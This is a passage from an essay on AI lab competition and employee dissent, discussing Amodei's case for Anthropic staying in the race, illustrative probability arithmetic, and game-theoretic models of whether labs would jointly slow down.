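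A more basic difficulty is that someone can worry about AI without objecting to what their lab is doing. Amodei's essay explains why someone might be worried and still want to build it. He thinks the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, that its benefits will be enormous, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He also expects that a lab stopping alone would lose its influence over the others.

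Amodei thinks some of that influence comes through recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a form of exit that happens before joining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates might name a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic. His bigger objection is that staying ahead speeds up the race. Amodei himself admits that Anthropic could also raise standards from second place, though less powerfully.

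A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put illustrative numbers on the argument for carrying on. Suppose things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and 60 per cent of the time if anyone else does. The benefit of staying in the race is smaller than that 20-point gap, because Anthropic might stay and still not come first. If its chance of coming first is 40 per cent, staying raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.4 × 20, or 8 percentage points. But its presence also makes the others hurry. If that lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 8 points, Anthropic would do better to stop, even alone and even if it is the most careful lab.

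Those two quantities could explain most of the disagreement between Coxon and the people who stayed. Nobody can measure either one, and everyone at Anthropic has a financial reason to think the first is large and the second small. An employee could believe that AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and still not object to the next training run. A dissenter looking for allies should therefore count the colleagues who think the company should act differently. At Anthropic they could be a small minority of a very worried workforce.

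That means the critical-mass view isn't refuted, but it explains less about Anthropic until someone counts the actual objectors. It also raises the question of whether labs, rather than employees, have a threshold. Each lab might slow down if enough of the others did, like the people in Granovetter's square.

Whether agreement alone could start that process depends on what a lab gains by racing while its rival slows. Suppose each of two labs gets 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If a lab gets 4 for racing alone, it does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma Axios has in mind, and sympathetic statements can't solve it, however many there are, because both labs can promise to slow down and then race. They need someone to check and enforce the agreement, which fits what the signatories asked the government to help develop.

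But a lab that races alone might cause a disaster that harms it too, so racing alone could be worth only 2. Each lab then prefers to slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In that case, a statement signed by staff at both labs could help a great deal by making each lab more confident that the other will slow down.

Employees could also turn the first situation into the second. If top researchers would leave any lab that broke an agreement to slow down, that lab would gain less by racing alone. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep such people, which suggests that at least some investors take the possibility seriously. The researchers would have to be serious about leaving, and they would need somewhere else to go that wasn't also racing.
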